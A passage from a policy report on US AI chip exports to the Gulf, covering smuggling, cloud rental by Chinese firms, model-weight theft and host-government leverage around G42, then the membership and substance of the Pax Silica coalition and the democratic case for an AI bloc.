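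American officials have since cautiously vouched for G42. In testimony reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Jacob Helberg told Congress that "to the best of his knowledge" G42 had cut its Chinese ties, and that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" to address American concerns. The Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff are more hostile. They say Xiao gave up his American citizenship and once ran a social media app that American agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. If true, this would show loyalty to Abu Dhabi rather than Beijing, but it still matters to anyone storing secrets in an Emirati data center.

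### Other Chinese ties in the region

G42's break did not extend to the rest of the Emirati state. The state-owned telecommunications company e& has continued to work with Huawei as well as Microsoft. In Saudi Arabia, where Huawei was already present, Tencent announced plans in February 2025 to invest $150 million in a cloud region.

The Gulf states' military ties with China are older and have little to do with AI. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to stop work on a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that it suspected had a military purpose. According to Middle East Eye, leaked American intelligence from 2023 suggested that construction had continued. The Chinese and Emirati air forces trained together in Xinjiang in 2023 and 2024, and the Saudi and Chinese navies held an exercise off the Saudi coast in October 2025.

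These ties give Chinese companies and officers regular, legitimate reasons to be in the Gulf, which makes spying easier to hide, though they do not show that chips or models have leaked. The Emirati government has not promised to end these ties. After a meeting in Washington in March 2026, its officials said they wanted closer alignment with American technology and standards while keeping the UAE's right to make its own decisions, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

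### Smuggling chips to China

A smuggler typically sets up a company outside China, orders servers for a plausible data center and ships them to China under a false label. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Dubai's free ports and many small traders suit illicit trade. Biden officials complained that the UAE was letting Russia evade sanctions, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies also mentions illicit Iranian banking there. Some AI chips have probably reached China through Emirati dealers, although no public evidence shows that the Emirati AI company G42 diverted any.

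Chips are much harder to steal from a big campus than from a small site. Nvidia sells GB300s mainly in racks of 72 that weigh well over a ton and need liquid cooling. The 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 would fill about 486 such racks, which an inspector could count in a day. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has mocked the idea that selling a chip to the UAE is like selling it to China. He is probably right about the campus, but the worry still applies to a trader ordering 16 chips for a rented office in Dubai, and BIS still requires a license for that sale.

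Enforcement is also weakest for small shipments. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that the chief of BIS considers its enforcement staff too small. Now that China can legally buy H200s, smugglers profit most from Blackwell chips, the kind the Gulf is receiving.

### Renting chips in the Gulf

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own. It can open an account with a cloud provider in Abu Dhabi, upload its data, run the training and download the finished weights. It can also sign up through a foreign subsidiary or an unrelated reseller, so that the provider never sees a Chinese name on the contract.

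For four months after the July 2026 rule, no published rule specifically capped how much computing power from newly delivered chips G42 could rent to Chinese customers. BIS filled this gap in November with its remote-access rule, which The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described in advance.

The November remote-access rule applies to G42. It is one of BIS's controls on end uses and end users, and the Federal Register text of the UAE rule says a company's approval does not override those separate controls.

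Its limit for all Chinese customers of a data center combined is 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts sites that operate as a single network together, so an operator cannot get around the limit by splitting one cluster across several buildings. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run a model it already had for its users.

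The rule depends on the exporter, or whoever transfers the chips later, knowing who the customers are. A large training run is hard to hide from the operator because it keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. But the operator may not know who is paying for it, especially if a reseller has little reason to ask.

There is no public record of a Chinese company renting a large cluster of advanced American chips in the Gulf, perhaps because few such chips had arrived before mid-2026. Still, Chinese companies seem more likely to gain access by renting chips than by smuggling them out of a data center campus. Inspectors counting rented chips would find none missing, and Chinese companies already often rent them in Southeast Asia.

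### Stealing model weights

A data center that runs a model must hold a copy of its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it out in a little over two hours. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives guards a better chance of noticing.

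A hacker, an employee or someone with access to the building could steal a model's weights. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Some newer processors keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, so even the machine's owner cannot easily read it. This helps against a dishonest technician, but a government laboratory with physical possession of the hardware and unlimited time would be harder to stop.

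The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), which an analyst wrote after a trip sponsored by the Emirati embassy, lists model weights among the things American lawmakers fear could reach China. Just Security argues that the July rule has made weights harder to protect, because Washington now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. No theft of frontier weights from a Gulf site is publicly known, so any estimate of how likely one is would be mostly guesswork. But a theft could do more harm than a shipment of smuggled chips, because copied weights cannot be taken back.

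Washington has also given up its most direct tool, the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which BIS removed in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the rule had also warned American cloud companies to be careful when a foreign firm's US subsidiary trained an advanced model and wanted to move the weights abroad. OpenAI, the future main tenant and co-operator of Stargate UAE, can now largely decide for itself which models to keep there. A cautious developer might serve Gulf customers with older models and keep its newest weights in the US, but the region would then be less useful to a bloc trying to spread the best American AI.

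### Seizure and pressure by the host

A government can take control of a data center without using soldiers. It can cut the power, delay permits, refuse visas to engineers or order the operator to hand over a customer's data.

No Gulf government is known to have done this to an American AI site, but the UAE has used its position as a host before. In 2010 it made Canada leave Camp Mirage, a military base near Dubai that supplied Canadian forces in Afghanistan, after Ottawa refused to give Emirati airlines more landing rights, an issue unrelated to the base.

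The history of Gulf oil suggests that host governments might take control gradually. In the 1970s the region's governments took over most of the Western companies' oil concessions, usually in stages and with compensation. Saudi Arabia finished buying out Aramco's American owners in 1980, and those companies continued to buy its oil and supply engineers. It is much easier to imagine Abu Dhabi gradually demanding more ownership, or a larger share of the chips, than ordering a police raid. Analysts have not produced credible estimates of either risk.

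### Which safeguards are written down

The UAE's main answer to these worries is G42's Regulated Technology Environment. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba promised extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols with regular audits and outside checks. ANI's *UAE-US AI partnership sets 'global benchmark' for secure tech cooperation* (2026) quotes him later calling it a "gold standard" under active oversight by both governments. MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips* lists staff screening, continuous monitoring, and separation of regulated systems from others.

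These measures are sensible, but most of what the public knows about them comes from G42 and the UAE. The table separates published rules from promises and proposals.

| Safeguard | Published American rule, late 2026 | Promised, reported or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| American operators | Eight American companies may import chips freely, but G42 does not have to use one | A reported 80 percent of chips for American companies |
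| Customer screening | License needed above 12 million TPP for Chinese-owned customers | G42's own checks on customers and uses |
| Inspections | BIS works with Emirati authorities through its officer's post in the UAE | Regular audits and outside checks, promised by the UAE |
| Location checks on chips | None | G42's tracking system; the Chip Security Act |
| Limits on storing weights | No specific license requirement | Developers' own policies |

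Saudi buyers have stricter formal obligations because they still need licenses, but the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list the security conditions on the 2025 approvals. At KAUST, a Saudi university, Commerce approved an outside security consultant for the part of the Shaheen III supercomputer that uses AI processors. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses the consultant's role and adds that the consultant's team helped design G42's environment while at another firm. Few people know these systems better, but the team's business depends on governments accepting the systems.

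G42 says its proposed framework will verify where each chip is, who physically controls it and whether its use is authorized. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) describes the plan as cryptographic tracking in place of periodic audits.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its responses. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 6,400 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, would take more than 60 milliseconds to respond to a server in Abu Dhabi. This method detects smuggling well unless someone extracts the key, but it cannot show who is renting the chip or what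 they are doing with it. G42's promise about authorized use is therefore harder to verify than its promise about location.

It is unclear how much of the tracking was working by late 2026. After the March meeting, the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" a shared view of the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). By July, *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) said that the tracking "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility". Almheiri is the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, and the first advanced chips had arrived only in May, so her claim may be a little premature.

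Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has stressed that trust must be "verified", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. Washington could act on that principle by making G42's promises a condition of renewing its approval in April 2027.

### Leverage before and after the chips arrive

Until the chips are delivered, Washington can refuse to ship them. The UAE can also reject Washington's conditions. In December 2021, when Washington wanted Huawei out of Emirati networks, the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters because it objected to the terms. But no other supplier can match Nvidia's chips in the quantities the UAE wants, so its threat to walk away is weaker for chips than for aircraft.

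After the chips are delivered, US leverage over the host country depends on who runs them. If Microsoft or OpenAI operates them, it can lock the accounts and erase the model weights within minutes, which would leave the host with idle processors. If G42 owns and runs them, the US government can stop spare parts, software updates and repairs, but the chips will keep working for some time.

Meta's experience gives a rough idea of how long the chips would last without replacements. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days from faulty processors or their memory. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of them a year, so an owner cut off from replacements would still have more than 80 percent after two years. The chips would lose value faster than they broke, because the newer GB300 does the work of nearly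 four H100s. An embargo would therefore push G42 out of frontier AI over several years, but it would do little to stop misuse that needed an immediate response.

Under BIS's November rule, data centers already providing significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies must get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". This threat works on an operator that wants to expand, but means much less to one that already has all the chips it needs.

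American companies also become more dependent on the site as it grows. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led the Biden White House's chip export policy, as saying that the July rule worsens a severe chip shortage and slows American AI development. He expects the UAE to become one of the world's most important computing centers. Emirati officials could then press for concessions by hinting that the next electricity connection might be late.

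For now that influence is small. According to Just Security, Iranian attacks kept Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain offline from early March until at least July, and American AI companies kept operating without them. The UAE also has a lot to lose, since Washington could freeze its American investments or withdraw military protection. The Gulf would have more influence if it held a tenth of the world's new AI chips, the top of Soliman's range. Washington could limit that influence by approving new capacity in stages and requiring American companies to keep enough spare capacity elsewhere.

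### How other places compare

Technology has also leaked through close allies. In 2021 and 2022, the American company Applied Materials sent about $126 million of chipmaking machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a restricted Chinese buyer without a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *News and Updates* (2026). The company paid a penalty of twice that amount. Like the Bosch sensors and the TSMC chip that reached Huawei, the machines passed through a country that BIS later put in Tier 1.

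Storing weights in California is not completely safe either. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers for the benefit of Chinese firms. A capable spy service would target an American data center as well as an Emirati one, but in the Gulf the host country's own intelligence service is an additional risk.

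The public evidence of chip smuggling and renting is much stronger for Southeast Asia than for the Gulf. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over about $390 million of servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. According to Quartz (2026), BIS's May guidance arose from the question of whether Chinese AI companies had obtained high-end processors through operations in countries like Malaysia. The Information has reported that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang, an executive linked to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, enabled more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed. At $40,000 each, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 would cost $1.4 billion, about a fifth of the sales The Information reported.

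This comparison somewhat favors the Gulf, because Southeast Asia had years of license-free access during which a problem could develop, while the Gulf monarchies have needed licenses since 2023 and received few chips. If Emirati imports grow to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, what happens to those chips will be a better test.

Governments in Tier 1 also put pressure on foreign technology companies. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted cloud data. That September the Dutch government issued an order giving itself power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, then suspended it seven weeks later. Apple could challenge the British order before a tribunal, and once both disputes became public, newspapers and legislators were free to criticize the governments. Abu Dhabi has a respected commercial court with foreign judges, but a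 company resisting a national security order there would be opposing Sheikh Tahnoon, who oversees both national security and G42.

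## Is Pax Silica the coalition, and who is in it?

Pax Silica is the closest thing to an American-led AI coalition. Between December 2025 and July 2026, 26 countries and the European Union signed its declaration. They include most of the important suppliers of chips, chipmaking machines and capital, but not Taiwan. The declaration is non-binding and does not mention democracy, and a signatory can still need an American license for every advanced chip it buys.

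### What the signatories agreed to

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is about 500 words long. Most of its sentences begin with verbs such as "recognize", "believe" and "encourage", which commit nobody to anything. In two slightly stronger passages, the signatories say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, from minerals to frontier models, and "intend" to cooperate more closely on economic and national security, for example by responding together to dumping, checking foreign investments and enforcing the rules that protect sensitive technology.

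A government could ignore all of this without breaking a treaty. The declaration creates no budget, secretariat or voting procedure and has no rules for admitting or expelling members. It doesn't define a trusted partner, so in practice each government decides whom it trusts, and Washington's opinion matters most because it controls the chips.

The Pax Silica text does not contain the words "democracy", "human rights" or "China". The closest it comes to a political condition is a preference for partners and suppliers "committed to fair market practices", which concerns how a country trades rather than how it chooses its rulers. Leaving out human rights is not unusual for a supply-chain agreement, but it distinguishes Pax Silica from the proposals for technology alliances that CNAS and Foreign Affairs published in 2020, which both made liberal democracy an entry requirement.

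NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a tougher version of the text. In it, the signatories recall President Trump's call for new economic alliances, want to keep sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern", and seek to build "only" trusted information networks. The Australian copy has none of this, and it describes dependencies on other countries as "excessive" rather than "coercive".

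The word "only" would have mattered because a government that builds only trusted networks presumably has to keep Huawei out of them, and the UAE's state telecommunications company still works with Huawei. The tougher text was probably an earlier draft, and if so, someone in the negotiations persuaded Washington to soften it.

### Capability as the entrance test

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, described it at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, as a coalition of capable partners. On this view, a country qualifies by contributing something the others need. Decode39's *Italy picks a side on AI. Rome joins the U.S.-led Pax Silica* credits Helberg with the related idea of "innovation sovereignty", which holds that a country can supply one part of the AI supply chain, rely on trusted partners for the rest, and still be sovereign.

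The early membership fits this description well. The Atlantic Council lists what each country contributes: chipmaking from Japan and South Korea, minerals from Australia, chip design from Israel and the United Kingdom, engineers from India, and energy and capital from the UAE and Qatar. WITA, a Washington forum on trade policy, thinks Washington chose the early signatories to control the supply-chain chokepoints that everyone else's AI depends on. It notes that they are neither the world's largest economies nor a classic Atlantic or Indo-Pacific alliance. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that the Trump administration is more broadly shifting the basis of American alliances from shared values to mutual technological leverage.

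Helberg's welcome to Norway shows how little a country's form of government matters for membership in Pax Silica. Norway is one of the freest countries in the world, but GovConExec quotes him praising its critical minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest. He could have praised a Gulf monarchy for the same assets, though its fund would be smaller.

A capability test excludes very few countries, though, because nearly every country has something to offer. Chile and Argentina have lithium, Panama has its canal, and Paraguay has abundant hydroelectric power. El Salvador's contribution is harder to identify. It joined in June 2026 with almost no chip industry and little capital to invest abroad.

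The test also fails to explain some absences. *Pax Silica: alliances, frontier and markets in the geopolitics of the chip*, an assessment by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, reports that American officials have compared the group to the G7. Two G7 members, Canada and France, have not signed for themselves. Canada takes part as an observer, although its minerals, hydropower and AI researchers would put it ahead of most countries that joined in June. Capability seems to better explain which countries Washington courts than which ones sign. The Netherlands, home of ASML, was still turning down American invitations in April.

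### Who joined, and when

The table lists the countries by signing date and by their rating in the 2024 edition of Freedom House's survey, also used above to test the Diffusion Rule's tiers.

| Signed | Free | Partly Free | Not Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Singapore | None |
| January 2026 | None | None | Qatar, UAE |
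| February 2026 | None | India | None |
| March to May 2026 | Finland, Norway, Sweden | Philippines | None |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Panama, Portugal | El Salvador, Paraguay | Kazakhstan |
| July 2026 | Italy | None | None |
| Total | 18 | 5 | 3 |

Published counts differ slightly. Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) gives 25 signatories in August, while Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties at the June summit in Washington, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten new countries that week, and the table lists eleven.

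The Netherlands probably accounts for much of the confusion. It attended the first summit, and some reports listed it as a founder, but the Atlantic Council still called it a nonsignatory in April. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists it among the new signatories in June. If the Netherlands counts as an early member, Norway was the fifteenth country to join, as GovConExec says, and ten more followed in June.

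Qatar was the first autocracy to join Pax Silica. It signed on January 12, 2026, as the eighth member, according to MeriTalk, and the UAE followed within days. Washington brought in both autocracies early, before India or any European Union country.

How democratic the group looks depends on where one draws the line. Eight of the 26, nearly a third, fall short of Freedom House's top rating. Of those, India, Paraguay and the Philippines still choose their leaders in competitive elections. Singapore and El Salvador are harder to classify. One party has governed Singapore since independence, and El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025. The other three, Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan, are clearly autocracies. Kazakhstan holds presidential elections, but they have never been seriously competitive.

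The membership is also very different from Tier 1 of the Diffusion Rule. Only 10 of the 25 countries that have joined the United States in Pax Silica were in Tier 1, and the other 15 were in Tier 2. Eight of the 18 foreign destinations in Tier 1 have not signed for themselves: Taiwan, Canada, New Zealand, France, Spain, Belgium, Denmark and Ireland.

The European Union's signature partly covers the last five. When it signed in June, the European Commission said the initiative would improve coordination among trusted allies and create opportunities for European business. But Decode39 notes that the Commission signed only for matters within the EU's powers. Member states still control export licensing, so Washington can infer little from the Commission's signature about how France would respond to a request to stop selling something to China.

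Saudi Arabia has not signed either, and the reason is unclear. It has plenty of energy and a larger sovereign fund than Qatar's, so it would pass any test of capability that Qatar passes. Its dealings with Chinese technology companies may be an obstacle, but the UAE had similar ties when it joined. Perhaps, though this is only a guess, Saudi Arabia sees little need for another document because it signed its own AI partnership with the United States a few weeks before the first summit. But the UAE had a bilateral agreement too.

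### The 35 countries of the AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, the State Department also presented a separate text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, which 35 countries signed. News reports sometimes treat these 35 as the members of Pax Silica, which makes the group look larger than it is.

The statement is about domestic AI policy. MLex describes it as a commitment to policies that favor growth over strict regulation. The UAE Embassy in Washington says it also supports private research and resilient supply chains. Kertai mentions wider access to AI and better digital infrastructure. A government can agree to all of this without promising to coordinate its export controls or investment screening with other governments.

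Italy signed the statement in June and the Pax Silica Declaration on July 31, after Foreign Minister Antonio Tajani pushed for it. The statement gives Washington an easy way to find out which governments might be willing to go further, as Italy did. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that works on technology competition with China, told Decode39 that Pax Silica was still "nascent" and that the test would be whether members turn political alignment into coordinated action.

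### Kazakhstan signs with both sides

In July 2026 China launched a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at a conference in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed up. Decode39 reports that Beijing is offering 5,000 training places, centers for cooperation on AI applications, and a weather-monitoring system for 30 countries. President Xi Jinping presented the plan as open and centered on the United Nations. In Decode39's view, the plan is open mainly in that it spreads Chinese technology, since participants do not get an equal say in governing it.

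Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and the State Department celebrated it as the first member from Central Asia. It then joined WAICO, and as of mid-August it was the only country known to have joined both.

*The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Washington's draft response, a letter obtained by Reuters and addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In it the State Department warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment rather than a "membership subscription". The draft does not name China. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change first, and the State Department declined to comment on a leaked document.

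The declaration does not forbid signatories from joining a Chinese organization, so Washington's draft would add a new exclusivity requirement for countries that had already signed. Some of the 35 recipients had not signed the declaration.

There is a reasonable argument for doing so. China used its near-monopolies in minerals to retaliate during the tariff war, and the main reason for admitting Kazakhstan was to have another source of minerals. That source is less useful in the emergency it was meant for if Beijing can put pressure on it. Members might also be reluctant to share plans for coping with Chinese restrictions if one of them is also meeting with Chinese officials.

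Kazakhstan has good reasons to ignore the argument. It borders both China and Russia, and Pax Silica has not promised it anything that would make up for a quarrel with either. Decode39 argues that countries that hedge will end up in someone else's supply chain with no say over its rules. That warning is more persuasive for Italy, whose factories compete with subsidized Chinese ones, than for a country that mainly wants to sell minerals to as many buyers as possible. Washington was also licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China when it drafted the letter, which weakens its case for choosing sides.

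Kazakhstan was still on lists of members in November. The declaration provides no way to remove a country, so Washington can realistically only stop inviting it to meetings or do the important work in a smaller group.

### The San Francisco Declaration

A smaller group of ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on November 15, 2026. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

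Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) says the signatories set out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure behind AI are sensitive and need protection. They also proposed five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, security hubs and resilience. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared endeavor.

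This could be more useful than the first declaration. Governments cannot coordinate export controls until they agree on what to control, and a common understanding of sensitive technology is a first step toward a common list. But so far the working groups are only a proposal, and the United States still writes its own list.

The ten signatories are the first ten countries to join Pax Silica. The countries that joined after February 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the Philippines, have not signed, and neither has the European Union or Taiwan. Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on December 3. The text may have grown out of talks among the early members, and others may sign later. The Europeans may also have had doubts about the subject. Before the EU joined in June, critics in Brussels worried that membership would limit its freedom to set its own export controls,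 and that worry applies most directly to the protection of sensitive technology.

Without the Netherlands and Taiwan, Pax Silica lacks ASML and TSMC, the two most important companies in the AI supply chain it wants to protect. Washington can reach both through its own export rules and separate talks with The Hague and Taipei, as it has for years. That works, but one would expect a coalition to handle this coordination among its members.

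The smaller group is also less democratic than the larger one. Four of its ten countries lack Freedom House's top rating, compared with eight of the larger group's 26. Two of the ten, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, are hereditary monarchies in which the ruler governs. Half of the ten had been in Tier 2 of the Diffusion Rule. If these ten are the core of the coalition, that core includes the two monarchies but not Germany or Norway.

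In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain. The blockade claim is exaggerated, since the declaration imposes no trade restrictions. Trump was due to meet Xi four days after the signing.

### What membership secures

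Countries that want chips have gained the least from membership. American export rules give Pax Silica members no special status. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration the same week that BIS's new license requirement for advanced chips took effect there. Swiss companies can buy the same chips without a license, though Switzerland has signed neither declaration.

Qatar signed the original Pax Silica declaration and Saudi Arabia did not, yet buyers in both countries still need a license for each order. The UAE got its better terms through a separate rule, six months after joining.

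Access to models is no more secure. In June 2026, the month of the second summit, a US order cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. An order based on nationality affects allies and rivals alike unless it makes exceptions. The declaration gives members no right to an exception, only a promise that signatories "will endeavor" to provide access to trusted partners. A hospital in Osaka or a ministry in London that relies on an American model could therefore lose access even though its government signed the declaration.

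Members get some practical help. Stanciuc mentions access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and the Atlantic Council says members receive "concierge" services when they want to buy American AI products. At the June summit, the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance. IANS reports it also announced a Foundry School to train workers with Stanford University and a platform, Pax Pass, that is meant to speed valuable AI goods across borders. A pilot project with Panama will test digital credentials for shipments of chips and minerals.

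Washington has proposed putting $250 million into an investment fund for energy and minerals, a small sum by the industry's standards. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent that much about every three hours in the third quarter of 2026. The fund could still matter for a few projects because a mine or refinery costs far less than a data center campus, especially if the members' sovereign funds add to it. Bureaucracy Times asks how the American share will be financed and who will monitor it.

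The Philippines, a treaty ally, has been offered something more substantial, a 4,000-acre industrial zone on Luzon. Philippine officials expect it to focus on advanced manufacturing rather than AI data centers. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, the head of the agency responsible for the land, said that Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel there to have diplomatic immunity. Manila refused. Helberg replied that his remarks had been taken out of context. He said he wanted legal certainty for investors and had not asked for immunity. Whoever is right, the terms of a Pax Silica project are evidently still open to negotiation after a country has signed.

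The Elcano Royal Institute interprets the arrangement as dividing countries into allies and clients. Allies supply part of the technology and become hard to replace, while clients buy chips and services on terms that Washington sets. The institute expects allies to be served first in a crisis. It regards the declaration as a political signal that neither creates nor removes any policy instrument.

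That seems right about the declaration, but the institute drew the line between allies and clients in the wrong place. It wrote when the EU was still a guest, and it attributed the exclusion of India and most of Southeast Asia to their lack of frontier capabilities. India joined soon afterward, followed by the Philippines and several Latin American countries with no frontier chip industry. Signing can no longer define an ally in this sense, because Paraguay is still a customer after signing, and Taiwan, which is nearly impossible to replace, has not signed.

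The Atlantic Council found a sign that Washington treats even its stronger partners partly as customers. The Commerce Department runs a program to export complete packages of American AI technology. Some companies had recommended letting trusted foreign suppliers join the consortiums that bid for it, but foreign firms appear to be ineligible. A Japanese or Swedish company would therefore be unable to share in the sales, even though its country helps secure the supply chain.

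In April, the Atlantic Council also wanted more support for processing minerals in the countries that mine them, easier movement of skilled workers among members, and common standards for AI products. The June summit partly addressed the first two, since Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan all have minerals and the Foundry School is meant to train workers. These steps don't yet answer the council's larger concern that members need to see value in the group beyond the next three years. The Trump administration leaves office in January 2029, and its successor could drop Pax Silica without having to repeal any rules.

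## Does including autocracies defeat the democratic argument?

The Pax Silica Declaration does not mention democracy, so its signatories can work with Qatar or the UAE without contradicting it. People who want the bloc to lead because its members are democracies have more to explain. Critics can put the objection to them in four steps:

1. A bloc of democracies deserves to lead because powerful AI is safer with governments that voters, courts and journalists can hold to account.
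2. The Gulf monarchies do not have such governments.
3. Membership gives those governments powerful AI.
4. Membership therefore weakens the case for the bloc's lead.

How far step 4 follows depends on what the new members get. A ministry that rents a chatbot gains far less than one that owns 35,000 advanced chips. Even a weakened justification may be good enough. A supporter could admit the UAE, accept that this weakens the argument somewhat, and still prefer the result to a Chinese lead.

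### Why accountable governments might be safer

People who defend the first premise worry about accidents, conquest and repression, and accountability protects against some of these better than others.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) blame the Chernobyl accident and the destruction of the Aral Sea on secrecy, suppressed dissent, targets set from above and officials' reluctance to report bad news. They expect the same habits to make AI development more dangerous. This argument mainly concerns who develops the most advanced models. Gulf developers have built their own models, such as Abu Dhabi's Falcon, but none at the frontier.

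Elections offer limited protection against conquest, because the people who might be conquered can't vote in them. American voters can remove a president who spies on them, but Panamanians and Iranians have no vote on who holds that office. Democracies have rarely fought one another, so Japan has reason to feel safer under an American lead than a Chinese one, but this gives little reassurance to countries that aren't democracies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

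The premise is strongest when applied to repression. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and productive workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that automation could free rulers from much of this dependence. Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to democracies, whose governments would also need their citizens less if machines did the work and the fighting. If he is right, a country's institutions today are a poor guide to how it will use AI in ten years.

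They are still some guide, because a country with independent courts and an opposition has a way to eventually limit what its government does. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a federal appeals court ruled the program unlawful and Congress ended it in 2015. This took two years and depended on a leak, but no Emirati court or legislature has ever imposed comparable limits on the state security service.

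### How the governments rate

The table gives ratings from Freedom House and from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem's lowest category, "closed autocracy", covers states that do not hold multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature.

| Country | Freedom House score out of 100 | Freedom House status | V-Dem category, 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
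| United States | 81 (2026 edition) | Free | Liberal democracy |
| Qatar | 25 (2024 edition) | Not Free | Closed autocracy |
| UAE | 18 (2026 edition) | Not Free | Closed autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 (2024 edition) | Not Free | Closed autocracy |

V-Dem's 2025 report covers 2024, so its category for the United States predates Trump's second term.

Scores on individual questions are more useful here than a total score, which can obscure what matters for AI. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country zero out of four on each of judicial independence, media freedom, government openness, freedom for human rights groups and the opposition's chance of gaining power. These are the institutions that would have to discover and stop a misuse of AI. The UAE gets two out of four for its safeguards against corruption, its joint highest score.

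Defenders of the Gulf governments could reply that other things restrain them. Their rulers want foreign investors, American protection and a good reputation, and they plan further ahead than politicians who face an election every few years. These concerns do restrain how the UAE treats Microsoft, but they do much less to protect an Emirati dissident or an Indian construction worker, since investors and allies have seldom objected to how either is treated.

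### Surveillance and imprisonment in the Gulf

The best-documented Emirati case is Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner. In 2016 he received text messages with links that promised information about torture in Emirati prisons. He sent the links unopened to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that they would have installed spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group on his iPhone. Police arrested him in 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for his online posts.

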